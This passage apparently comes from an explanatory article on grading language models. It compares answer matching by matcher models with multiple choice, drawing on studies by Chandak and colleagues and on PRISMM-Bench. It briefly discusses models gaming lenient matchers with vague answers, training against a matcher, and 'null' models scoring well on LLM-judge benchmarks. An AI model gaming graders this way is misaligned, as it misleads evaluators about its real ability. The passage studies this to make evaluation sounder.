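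Khatore and colleagues conclude that the tricks don't raise scores, except in some cases with the smallest matcher, Gemma 2 2B. But in their detailed results, Qwen2.5-7B's average score rose slightly in seven of eight comparisons when it gave vague answers and the matchers could award partial credit. This is another reason to prefer yes-or-no grading for questions with one answer.

The choice of matcher made more difference than the tricks did. Gemma 2 2B passed far more responses than the other three models, and on some question sets it passed every response. Chandak and colleagues found that small Qwen3 models match answers well, but that evidently isn't true of every small model.

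These tests show that the matchers resist simple tricks, but they don't show whether a determined attempt at cheating would succeed. Every question got the same instructions, and nobody searched for wording that a particular matcher would accept. A model may also simply answer worse when it is told to be vague, which would lower its score even with a matcher that accepted vague answers too readily. Human grades for the altered answers would separate the two explanations. Training a model against a matcher would test the matcher much harder, because training strengthens whatever earns credit. Chandak and colleagues didn't study this, but they cite work in which "null" models, which ignore the question, did well on benchmarks that use language models as judges.

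### The case for keeping the options

Selch, Hou and colleagues (2025) considered free answers for *PRISMM-Bench* but decided against them. Their benchmark contains 384 inconsistencies that reviewers found in scientific papers, such as a figure that contradicts the text. Models have to identify each inconsistency from four options. To test free answers, the researchers had eight models describe some of the inconsistencies in their own words. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 and GLM-4.5V then scored how closely each description agreed with the reference, from 1 to 5.

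Selch and colleagues report three problems. The graders disagreed enough to move some models two or three places in the ranking. Scoring the same answer again could give a different result, because GPT-5 has no setting that makes its output fully repeatable. The graders also seemed to favour models from their own families. Multiple choice avoids these problems because a program can grade it by comparing letters, which always gives the same mark.

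The evidence that the graders favoured themselves is weak. GPT-5 ranked itself first, but Gemini ranked GPT-5 above itself when it graded without the relevant parts of the paper, and itself above GPT-5 when it had them. GLM ranked itself fourth or fifth, about where the other two graders had put it. All three graders placed Gemini and GPT-5 in the top two. The larger changes in rank were among the weaker models, whose scores were often within a few tenths of a point of each other.

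The test also used a demanding kind of grading, because it required rating how similar two descriptions were on a scale from 1 to 5. Answer matching requires only a judgment of whether they mean the same. The three graders in the news study marked answers right or wrong, agreed on nearly 95% of them, and ranked the chatbots identically. Chandak and colleagues obtained almost the same ranking from three different matchers, with no significant changes, and found no sign that models favoured their own answers. They recommend that everyone who uses a benchmark run the same downloadable model as the matcher, at its most repeatable setting. This also prevents a company from changing or withdrawing the grader.

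These replies are strongest for short answers. The answers in the news study were names, dates and numbers, and the questions from MMLU-Pro and GPQA had each passed a check that they had only one correct answer. A description of what is wrong with a figure can be partly right, or can identify a real fault other than the expected one. Yes-or-no grading would make the marks for such descriptions more consistent, but it wouldn't make them correct. The objection from Selch and colleagues still applies to answers of this kind.

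A repeatable score can still be invalid, though, and the answer options in *PRISMM-Bench* also had serious faults. Gemini 2.5 Flash at first scored 57.6% on the identification task without seeing any part of the paper. Making the options equally long lowered this to 48.1%, and shortening them to noun phrases lowered it to 38.2%. Selch and colleagues then replaced the sentences in the options with a fixed set of labelled fields, such as the claim, the evidence against it and the source of each. The score without the paper fell to 34.0%, still nine points above chance, and the score with the paper fell from 79.4% to 69.5%.

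Chandak and colleagues suggest publishing a multiple-choice score next to the matched score for as long as matchers might be open to manipulation. Options normally make a question easier, so a model that did very well on matched answers but not on multiple choice would look suspicious.
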